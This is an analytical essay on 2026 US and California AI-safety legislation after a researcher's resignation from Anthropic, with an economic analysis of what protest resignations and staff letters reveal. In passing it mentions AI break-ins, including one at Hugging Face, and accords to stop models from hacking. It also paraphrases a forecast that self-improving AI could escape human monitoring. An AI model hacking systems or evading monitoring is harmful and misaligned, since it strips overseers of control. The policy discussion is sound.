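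None of these proposals had an easy path to becoming law. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* found no clear consensus on what a final bill should contain, or on whether federal rules should override state ones. Obernolte hadn't joined the revised FRONTIER Act. The next House Speaker, Hakeem Jeffries, hadn't ruled out a special panel on AI, but Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their committees' jurisdiction. House members from both parties started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members and plans to help write bills.

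Trump could also veto any bill that passed. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. The new Democratic majorities fall well short of both, so they would need many Republican votes.

### Staff warnings or break-ins?

The table groups the main responses by whether work on them had begun before Coxon posted on 8 September. The fourth column gives the most likely trigger for each, inferred from dates and stated reasons unless the sponsors named one.

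| Date, 2026 | Response | Begun before 8 September? | Likeliest prompt | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 June | Order on voluntary government review of models | Yes | Cyber risks of new models | Cameron |
| 23 July | FRONTIER Act | Yes | Earlier draft, then the break-ins | WLRN |
| 23 July | AI Kill Switch Act | Yes | Hugging Face break-in | Broadband Breakfast |
| 3 September | Plan to ban superintelligence | Yes | Fear of losing control | WLRN |
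| 9 September | California's auditor laws signed | Yes, passed by 31 August | General concern about safety | Mondaq |
| 9 September | OpenAI's call for mandatory rules | Unclear | Its own agents | The Korea Times |
| 9 September | Stop Rogue AI Act announced | Probably | Hugging Face break-in, which its sponsors cite | WLRN |
| 9–11 September | Lawmakers' statements | No | Coxon | The Korea Times |
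| 12 September | Amodei's essay | Partly, in the July letter | Coxon for the timing | WLRN |
| 14 September | Senate draft reported | Yes | A 2023 bill | Stan |
| 18 September | Newsom's order speeding up the auditor laws | No | Unclear | Mondaq |
| 29 September | White House accord | Partly, in the August meeting | Break-ins and calls for regulation | IANS |
| 10 November | American AI Security Act | Unclear | Cyber and weapons risks | MeriTalk |
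| By 4 December | SAFE AI Act draft and MONITOR Act | Unclear | Break-ins and the debate over pacing | Hashim and colleagues |

Of the entries, only the lawmakers' statements clearly respond to Coxon. When the sponsors of a measure named an event, they usually named the break-ins. The accord fits this pattern, since its signatories promised to stop models from hacking, and its four layers don't mention employees who raise concerns. The main exception is the federal whistleblower bill, whose sponsors cite OpenAI's staff contracts, but it covers how staff are treated and not how AI is developed.

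The events of July show that a serious incident could lead to bills without a resignation. It is harder to say what would have happened that autumn if Coxon had stayed at Anthropic. Some of the bills would surely have come anyway, but Cruz might not have discussed catastrophic risk on daytime television, and Amodei and his rivals might not have agreed in public within days of each other. The staff who signed the July letter contributed to the idea of pacing, but two companies also supported it by then, and nobody has shown how it got into the SAFE AI Act.

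### Compared with the response to the 2024 departures

By early December 2026, the clearest changes in law since the resignation were in California. Newsom's order of 18 September brought forward some of the deadlines in the auditor laws by about a year. He also asked experts how to strengthen the state's safety rules, and his order raised the possibility of placing verifiers inside frontier labs and creating a "kill switch" that the government could verify. Regulators had not yet had a chance to enforce the auditor laws, and the accord had no enforceable terms.

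The push to override state AI laws had weakened. The original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reports, and Thune's draft would have overridden state AI laws. Hashim and colleagues compare three bills, none of which would override stricter state laws, and call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

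After the 2024 departures, senators asked OpenAI about its contracts and its promise of computing power, held a hearing, and later introduced a bill to protect whistleblowers. The 2026 response focused much more on the models themselves, and several proposals would let officials stop a release, a large change in what Congress is willing to discuss. OpenAI also went from opposing California's 2024 bill to asking for mandatory national rules.

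Newsom's record suggests the change has been limited. In 2024 he vetoed a bill that would have required labs to take precautions, and the laws he signed in 2026 set standards for auditors without requiring labs to hire them.

Three months is also a short time to judge by. SB 53 became law in California 16 months after the OpenAI resignations of May 2024, and the governor vetoed an earlier bill in between. Sixteen months after Coxon's thread will be January 2028. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, won a seat in the US House in November and has proposed federal safety standards, independent checks and fines for companies that break the rules.

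## How much should the public infer from a resignation or a letter?

When someone resigns over safety and gives up money to do it, the public can be fairly confident that they mean what they say. The resignation is much weaker evidence that they are right, because a company with thousands of employees will probably lose someone in protest whether the danger is grave or modest. Several resignations would be strong evidence if each person had decided independently, but the people most afraid of AI often know each other and have read the same books. A letter that the employer supports is little evidence of how strongly any one signatory feels, though it can show how common a view is.

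### What a sacrifice proves

*Job Market Signaling* (1973), by the economist Michael Spence, explains how a difficult act can persuade people. Employers can't see which applicants are able. Suppose able people find it easier to finish a degree, and graduates earn just enough extra to make the effort worthwhile only for them. Then only able people will get degrees, and employers can trust a degree as a sign of ability even if the course taught nothing useful.

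An expensive act is good evidence of a quality only if it is easier for people who have that quality than for people who are faking it. Giving up shares meets this condition. Someone who only wants attention loses the full value of the shares, while someone who thinks AI may kill everyone within a few years has less reason to save for old age and may hate profiting from the company. This is why Daniel Kokotajlo's willingness to lose about $2 million was so persuasive in 2024.

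Giving up shares suggests that a researcher is sincere, but not that they are right, because a sincere researcher who is mistaken would be just as willing to make the same sacrifice.

Jacob Coxon's sacrifice was more mixed. Axios' *Scoop* quotes him saying that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That was true, but he still owned shares in OpenAI. Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026) points out that most of his former colleagues had just become multimillionaires when Anthropic went public in November. He might eventually have earned as much, but he had been there only a few months and would have needed to stay for years.

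His promise to give away the value of his OpenAI shares is weaker evidence. NDTV reports that he said at Stanford he would donate the money if he thought it would change anything, and mockery followed. Someone who only wanted the mockery to stop would have had a good reason to make the same promise.

Speaking out can also bring rewards. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* lists podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at lobby groups, while granting that these don't invalidate the warnings. A reward weakens the signal only if the person expected it when they resigned. Coxon had little reason to expect one, since most earlier resigners had reached small audiences. Anyone who has resigned since September 2026 has seen what happened to him, so their resignations are probably slightly weaker signals than his.

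### When talk is cheap

Most insider warnings come without a sacrifice that outsiders can measure. Economists call a statement cheap talk if it takes no sacrifice to make, commits the speaker to nothing and can't be checked. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that cheap talk can still be informative if the speaker and the listener want nearly the same thing, and that it gets vaguer as their interests diverge.

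Suppose a researcher knows how dangerous AI is on a scale from 0 to 100, and the public thinks every level equally likely. The researcher wants people to act as if the danger were 10 points higher than it is, perhaps because she thinks they are generally too relaxed. If people believed exact numbers, she would say 60 when the truth was 50. They know this, so they don't believe exact numbers. In Crawford and Sobel's standard example, the most she can credibly tell them is whether the danger is above or below 30. If she wanted to push them up by 25 points or more, she couldn't credibly tell them anything.

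Her reassurances are therefore more informative than her alarms. "Below 30" narrows things down a lot, whereas "above 30" covers most of the scale. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic research leader who put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%, also wrote that he thought the risk from present models was low, according to Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026). People who suspect him of exaggerating have particular reason to believe that second statement. (People who suspect him of protecting his employer should do the opposite.)

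Someone who signs a letter anonymously risks little, so the signature is weak evidence of strong feeling. But the signer can't become famous or get a book deal from it either, which removes a common reason for suspicion. An anonymous signature is about as informative as an answer to a confidential staff survey, provided someone trustworthy has checked that the signer works where they claim to.

When an employer endorses a letter, as with the one that OpenAI and Anthropic staff signed in July 2026, someone who hardly worries about AI could sign it to please a manager. The signatures therefore don't separate worried staff from indifferent staff in the way Spence described. The letter is more useful as a count. Andrew Trask's rough figure of 9.8% of Anthropic's staff takes into account both the number who signed and the size of the company. Company size matters a great deal in judging such a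 count, and outsiders almost never get both numbers with resignations.

### What one resignation should change

At a hypothetical company with 2,000 staff, each employee has a 0.05% chance of resigning in protest in any year if the risks of the company's work are modest, and a 0.1% chance if they are grave. These figures are invented, since nobody knows the real ones, but they show how the inference works.

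If each of 2,000 employees independently has a 0.05% chance of resigning in protest in a given year when the risks are modest and a 0.1% chance when they are grave, then on average one person a year will resign in protest in the modest case and two in the grave case. The chance of at least one protest resignation in a year is about 63% (1 − 0.9995^2000) in the modest case and about 86% (1 − 0.999^2000) in the grave case.

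A member of the public who thinks there is a 20% chance that a company is taking grave risks should raise that to about 25% on hearing that somebody there has resigned in protest. Among 1,000 such companies, 200 would be taking grave risks and 800 modest ones. Over a year, about 173 of the 200 and 506 of the 800 would have at least one protest resignation. Of those 679 companies, 173, or about 25%, would be taking grave risks.

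| Protest resignations in a year | Chance if risks are modest | Chance if risks are grave | Belief that risks are grave, starting from 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 37% | 14% | 8% |
| Exactly one | 37% | 27% | 16% |
| At least one | 63% | 86% | 25% |
| Exactly two | 18% | 27% | 27% |
| Exactly three | 6% | 18% | 42% |
| Exactly five | 0.3% | 3.6% | 75% |

In the second row, a resignation makes the risks seem less likely to be grave, because one is the number to expect on average if they are modest. Someone who has counted carefully and found only one should therefore be slightly reassured. The third row is the one to use after hearing about a resignation without knowing how many others there were.

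At least one resignation among the 2,000 is 63% likely when the risks are modest, so news of one couldn't raise the 20% probability of grave risks above about 28%, even if grave risks made people far more than twice as likely to resign. The size of the group matters more. In a team of 25 with the same individual rates, a resignation would be rare in both cases but almost exactly twice as likely if the risks were grave, so news of one would raise the 20% to about 33%. This works only if the public was already watching that team. The company has many teams, and a resignation from at least one of them is likely even when the risks are modest, so picking out a team after somebody has left it gives much weaker evidence.

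Resignations are evidence of danger only if people are more likely to resign when the danger is greater. If people resign in protest mainly because of their temperament or politics, they will do so at nearly the same rate whether or not the danger is serious, and the public can infer little from even five resignations.

### Why five may not count as five

The 75% in the last row assumes that the five people decided independently. If one person resigned for their own reasons and the other four were friends who would have followed regardless of the risk, only one decision was informative, and the right row is "exactly one", with a belief of 16%. If the five were two groups of friends, each acting together, the belief is 27%. The same five resignations can therefore justify anything from mild reassurance to serious alarm, depending on how the people influenced one another.

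Some departures clearly influenced others. Rosie Campbell gave Miles Brundage's departure from OpenAI as one of her reasons for leaving. Two Google DeepMind researchers announced that they were leaving in the same month as Coxon, and according to Goertzel, Coxon told *Time* magazine that he hoped to do work similar to that of Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project. None of these people was necessarily copying anyone. Coxon's example could have given the two DeepMind researchers the courage to say what they already thought, in which case their views are separate evidence even though the timing of their announcements is not.

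Resignations can also reflect beliefs that staff held before they joined. If a lab hires twice as many people who already fear AI, it can expect twice as many protest resignations even if its models are no more dangerous. Grave risks produce the same doubling in the example, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right unless they know whom the lab has been hiring.

Goertzel argues that Coxon brought his fears to the labs rather than acquiring them there. He says Coxon was a fellow of Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology", in 2021, before he had worked on a frontier model. The college has reportedly taken money from funds associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good possible and worries a lot about AI. Goertzel also notes that 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers service, has long advised people to join frontier labs and change them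 from within. He infers Coxon's earlier views from where Coxon studied and who gave him a scholarship, and quotes nothing Coxon wrote at the time. Even if Goertzel is right, Coxon resigned after three years at the labs, which could have made him more worried or less.

A resignation or letter would be better evidence if the person had changed their mind. Geoffrey Hinton is the clearest example in this history, because he had thought general AI was decades away and then decided he was wrong. The public would learn more from one sceptic who joined a lab and left frightened than from several people who were already frightened when they joined.

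### The charge of advertising

Many critics think the warnings help AI companies sell their products. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour applies Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype", meaning criticism that both feeds hype and feeds on it. He doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say, but he thinks a machine powerful enough to kill everyone also looks worth a huge share of society's money.

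Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, agrees that the risks can be real while talk of them brings in investors. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), he argues that companies worth trillions need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that fear of extinction helps sell it whether or not anyone intends it to. He compares Coxon's thread with the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Hundreds of billions of dollars of investment followed that letter.

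The Straits Times column *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* suggests how warnings about AI might work as marketing. Research going back to the 1940s found that people who admit weaknesses in their own argument are more persuasive, especially to educated or sceptical audiences. An executive who admits that his product is frightening may therefore seem more honest about everything else.

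Jensen Huang of Nvidia has made the bluntest accusation. *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'* (Hong, 2026) quotes him putting the chance of the world ending by 2030 at 0% and saying that the people spreading fear must have ulterior motives, though he didn't know what they were. He then suggested one, that the companies were asking "to be relieved of the laws we do have". Huang has a motive too, since Nvidia sells the chips and a slowdown would probably hurt it. An interest in calm or in alarm doesn't make an executive wrong. But 0% is a much stronger claim than Coxon's critics need, and Huang offered no calculation for it.

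The best reply to the claim that the warnings are advertising is that they make terrible advertising. Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, says he would call the FBI if a door-to-door salesman offered him a microwave that might destroy the human race. Big Technology adds that the warnings led politicians to call for pauses just as the companies needed rapid growth to justify their share prices. Serazio's own research also gives the companies some defence, because he studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found that they promoted empowerment and efficiency. If companies thought extinction sold chatbots, some of them would presumably have mentioned it in their commercials.

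Investors are a different audience from people who buy chatbots. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86*, Anthropic seems to have used its progress in getting AI to build AI as a selling point to investors, claiming that faster development was "strengthening our leadership position". Coxon calls that same progress a gamble with people's lives. The success of Anthropic's November share sale doesn't show whether the warnings helped, because nobody can observe what the shares would have sold for without them.

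The accusation fits executives, who keep their shares and their jobs, far better than people who have resigned, though it could apply to Coxon because of his OpenAI shares. If the argument is only that warnings happen to help the companies, as Serazio says, that has no bearing on whether the warnings are true.

### An unusual worldview and missing evidence

Nathan Lambert considers Coxon sincere but thinks people at frontier labs are out of touch. He reports that he and his friends outside OpenAI and Anthropic commonly find that people at the labs, especially Anthropic, work with "a religious energy", and he expects this to distort their forecasts. He says they trust themselves so much because many of them bet on AI early and have repeatedly been right about its progress. That record is evidence about their judgement, but it consists of predictions about what AI can do, and they have no record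 of predicting extinctions.

Lambert's disagreement is also technical. The lab researchers expect self-improving AI to accelerate without limit and escape human monitoring. He expects much smaller gains, because people still have to build models and decide how to use computing power, and because AI remains weak at intuition and creativity even though it is superhuman at some kinds of mathematics. The public can't settle this by counting resignations, since the people resigning all take the same side.

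In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball is dismayed that journalists hardly asked where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from and assumed that people who build a technology must know best. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender on "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle" and argues that the industry has imposed the extinction story on everyone else. He is right that training models doesn't make anyone an authority on how a civilisation might end. His account of where that story came from is less convincing, because the earlier warnings he lists include those of the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking, neither of whom worked for an AI company.

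In Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, the journalist Josh Marshall dismisses lab staff who announce personal probabilities of extinction as a "very, very strange niche community" with no basis for its figures. He agrees with Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, that most of them know very little about the fields, such as biology, from which they expect the disaster to come. Marcus nevertheless found Coxon's account of the labs disconcerting and plausible, though he thought Coxon had exaggerated what AI would do soon.

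People outside the labs share the worry, though. Smith cites a 2023 survey of 800 published AI researchers in which about a third put the chance of human extinction or something comparably bad at 10% or more. Hubinger's estimate would be unremarkable in that group. But the respondents were all AI researchers, and those most interested in the question may have been more likely to answer it, so the survey shows only that the worry extends beyond Anthropic.

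Critics also complain that the warnings disclose nothing new. Jones (2026), writing for a campaign against AI, repeats this complaint in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*. But Axios thought it reckless not to take the warnings seriously when they came from people who see unreleased models.

Hubinger's remark about present models complicates that defence. If today's models are low-risk and the worry is about superintelligence, then nobody has seen the dangerous system, including the people at Anthropic. The advantage Anthropic's staff have over an informed outsider is knowing how quickly the work is speeding up. Hubinger did say that progress towards AI that improves itself was faster than Anthropic had expected. That knowledge is useful, but it supports a warning that progress is fast much better than it supports a particular estimate of the chance of death.

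### The colleagues who stay

Almost everyone at the frontier labs has kept working there. A sceptic might ask why more of them haven't left if the danger is as clear as Coxon says.

The worked example already accounts for the staff who stay. In it, about 1,998 of the 2,000 stay even if the risks are grave, so their staying is only weak evidence that the risks are modest. A year with no protest resignations lowers the belief that the risks are grave only from 20% to 8%. Contracts that pay staff to keep quiet would weaken this evidence further.

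People who stay may also be frightened, like the Anthropic staff who, in Coxon's account, feel they have to win the race. Hubinger agrees with the warning and has kept working. Smith suggests that some may stay because they hope a successful superintelligence would let them live far longer, a reason people rarely discuss. Many staff also have shares worth millions of dollars that they would lose by leaving early.

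The people who find the risk intolerable are the least likely to join a lab. Lab staff are therefore probably more relaxed about the danger than equally knowledgeable people elsewhere, and their decision to stay is weaker evidence about the risk than it would be if the labs had hired at random. Roughly nine in ten Anthropic employees didn't sign the July letter, which their employer supported, and some of them must have disagreed with it. Others may have been busy or on holiday, or may dislike petitions.

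### Does leaving remove the best critics?

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) distinguishes two responses to an organisation in decline. People can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Exit can destroy voice, because those who care most about quality tend to leave first. One of the economist's examples was the Nigerian railway, which continued to give poor service after lorries began to compete with it. The customers who would have complained most forcefully switched to lorries, and the managers could tolerate the lost revenue because they had government support.

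A frontier lab that wants to move fast may miss a departing safety researcher's skills, but it won't miss the arguments. When Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, their team lost the two people with the standing to fight for its computing power, and the company broke up the team within days.

Hirschman also saw that people can't always escape an organisation's effects by leaving it. A customer who changes to a better shop no longer has to care about the old one, but a researcher who thinks a lab may kill everyone would still fear that after resigning. Hirschman thought such a person has reason either to stay and argue or to leave and fight the organisation from outside. He even saw some value in officials who lacked the courage to resign from a government on a dangerous course, because a few sensible people would still be inside when a crisis came.

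Coxon told his Stanford audience that he might have more impact "by staying and doing safety research", NDTV reports, and he didn't rule out going back. His exit took little safety work away from the labs, since he had been making models more capable. If anything, it slightly slowed that work, which he objected to, until Anthropic replaced him.

Threatening to quit can give staff's objections a force that quitting can't. Coxon claimed at Stanford that the labs pay "lip service" to slowing down to avoid a mass exodus. If he's right, staff who might quit already influence what the companies say, though not necessarily what they do. Alex Turner's failed campaign at Google DeepMind relied on the same idea.

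These people had mostly failed to change their labs' decisions from the inside before they resigned. Leike had spent months asking for computing power, and Turner had spent months arguing against the Pentagon contract. When people leave after such efforts, the lab loses an objection it was already ignoring, and the public hears about it for the first time. The lab probably loses more when someone resigns early or has only just joined a decision-making group. Nobody has measured whether labs became less careful after their critics left, and the effect would be hard to separate from the pressures that made the critics leave.

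Few people who resign because they object to something give that reason when they leave. Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck studied senior American officials who left the federal government between 1900 and 1970, and reported in *Resignation in Protest* (1975) that fewer than one in ten protested publicly. Most left quietly, which kept them on good terms with colleagues and available for other jobs. Weisband and Franck thought public protest was easier for British ministers, who keep their seats in Parliament when they resign, can explain the decision there and may well return to office.

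AI researchers are more like the American officials. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so someone who denounces one may worry about working for the others. This makes a public protest a stronger signal, but it also means that outsiders should expect many silent objectors for every Coxon, and can't tell them apart from people who left for a higher salary. Some researchers do find a way back into the industry. Leike moved to Anthropic and kept working on alignment. Paul Christiano, who wasn't known for resigning, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and said in the same week that the industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level (quoted in Ghaffary, 2026, *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*). He has criticized the company publicly while keeping his position, which few employees can do.

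### Repeated warnings and complacency

Jones thinks that repeated predictions of doom weaken people's judgement until they no longer know what to believe, but he offers no data. The usual example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI held back in 2019 because it might be too dangerous. The company eventually released it and, as The Straits Times' columnist wrote, nothing happened except that people became more curious about OpenAI. That was a company's warning about its own product, and the people who have resigned shouldn't be blamed for it, but the public may not distinguish between the two kinds of warning.

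The best evidence on false alarms comes from weather forecasting, and it is mixed. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false, presumably because residents had stopped taking shelter. In *Crying Wolf* (1998), Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied people on the Carolina coast who had received orders to evacuate before two hurricanes in 1996. They found that earlier false alarms had little influence on whether people left for the next storm.

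A tornado warning turns out true or false within the hour, and residents experience many of them. A warning of extinction by the end of the decade can't be proven false until the decade ends, so a 2026 without disaster is hardly any evidence against it. It may be reasonable to ignore a fifth warning that adds nothing to the fourth, but people would be complacent if they became less worried merely because the disaster hadn't happened yet.

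That danger grows if someone sets a date and the date passes. If Hubinger is right that the chance of extinction within ten years is a little over 10%, the odds are almost nine to one that humanity will survive those years, and most people will then conclude that he was wrong. Coxon's "by the end of the decade" is easier to quote than a probability, but it will be harder to defend in January 2031.

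So far the polls show little sign of fatigue, since about as many people thought AI could be catastrophic in October 2026 as in May 2023. Coxon also reached far more people than anyone before him, which would be unlikely if the public had stopped listening. But surveys measure what people believe, and fatigue might first affect what they bother to read or do.

Reassurance from staff who stay could have a similar effect. A reader might reasonably take comfort from Hubinger's belief that Anthropic is trying its best, or from the company's employment of such worried people. The Center for AI Safety argues that Anthropic benefits from such a "halo effect" even among safety groups, which have criticised it relatively little because they assume it is the most responsible developer. In November the center led the MisAnthropic Statement, which accused the company of cultivating a responsible image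 while racing towards superintelligence. More than 1,000 people signed it, including Nobel laureates.

Money may also keep some groups quiet. The center calls Anthropic's leaders "roughly" the sole funder of AI safety work and says researchers fear losing grants or jobs if they criticise the company. "Sole" is an exaggeration. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, depends on a $36 million grant from the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving, but also that the next wave of AI safety funding depends on AI companies going public. The public needs independent experts to judge whether an insider's warning is right, and many of the most likely candidates have a financial interest in the companies doing well.

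Nobody seems to have tested whether any of this makes the public less worried. The evidence suggests that reassurance from the leaders of AI companies has little effect, since most Americans distrust them. Reassurance from an ordinary researcher might work better, but journalists mostly quoted Hubinger's 10% figure and left out his view that today's models are low-risk.
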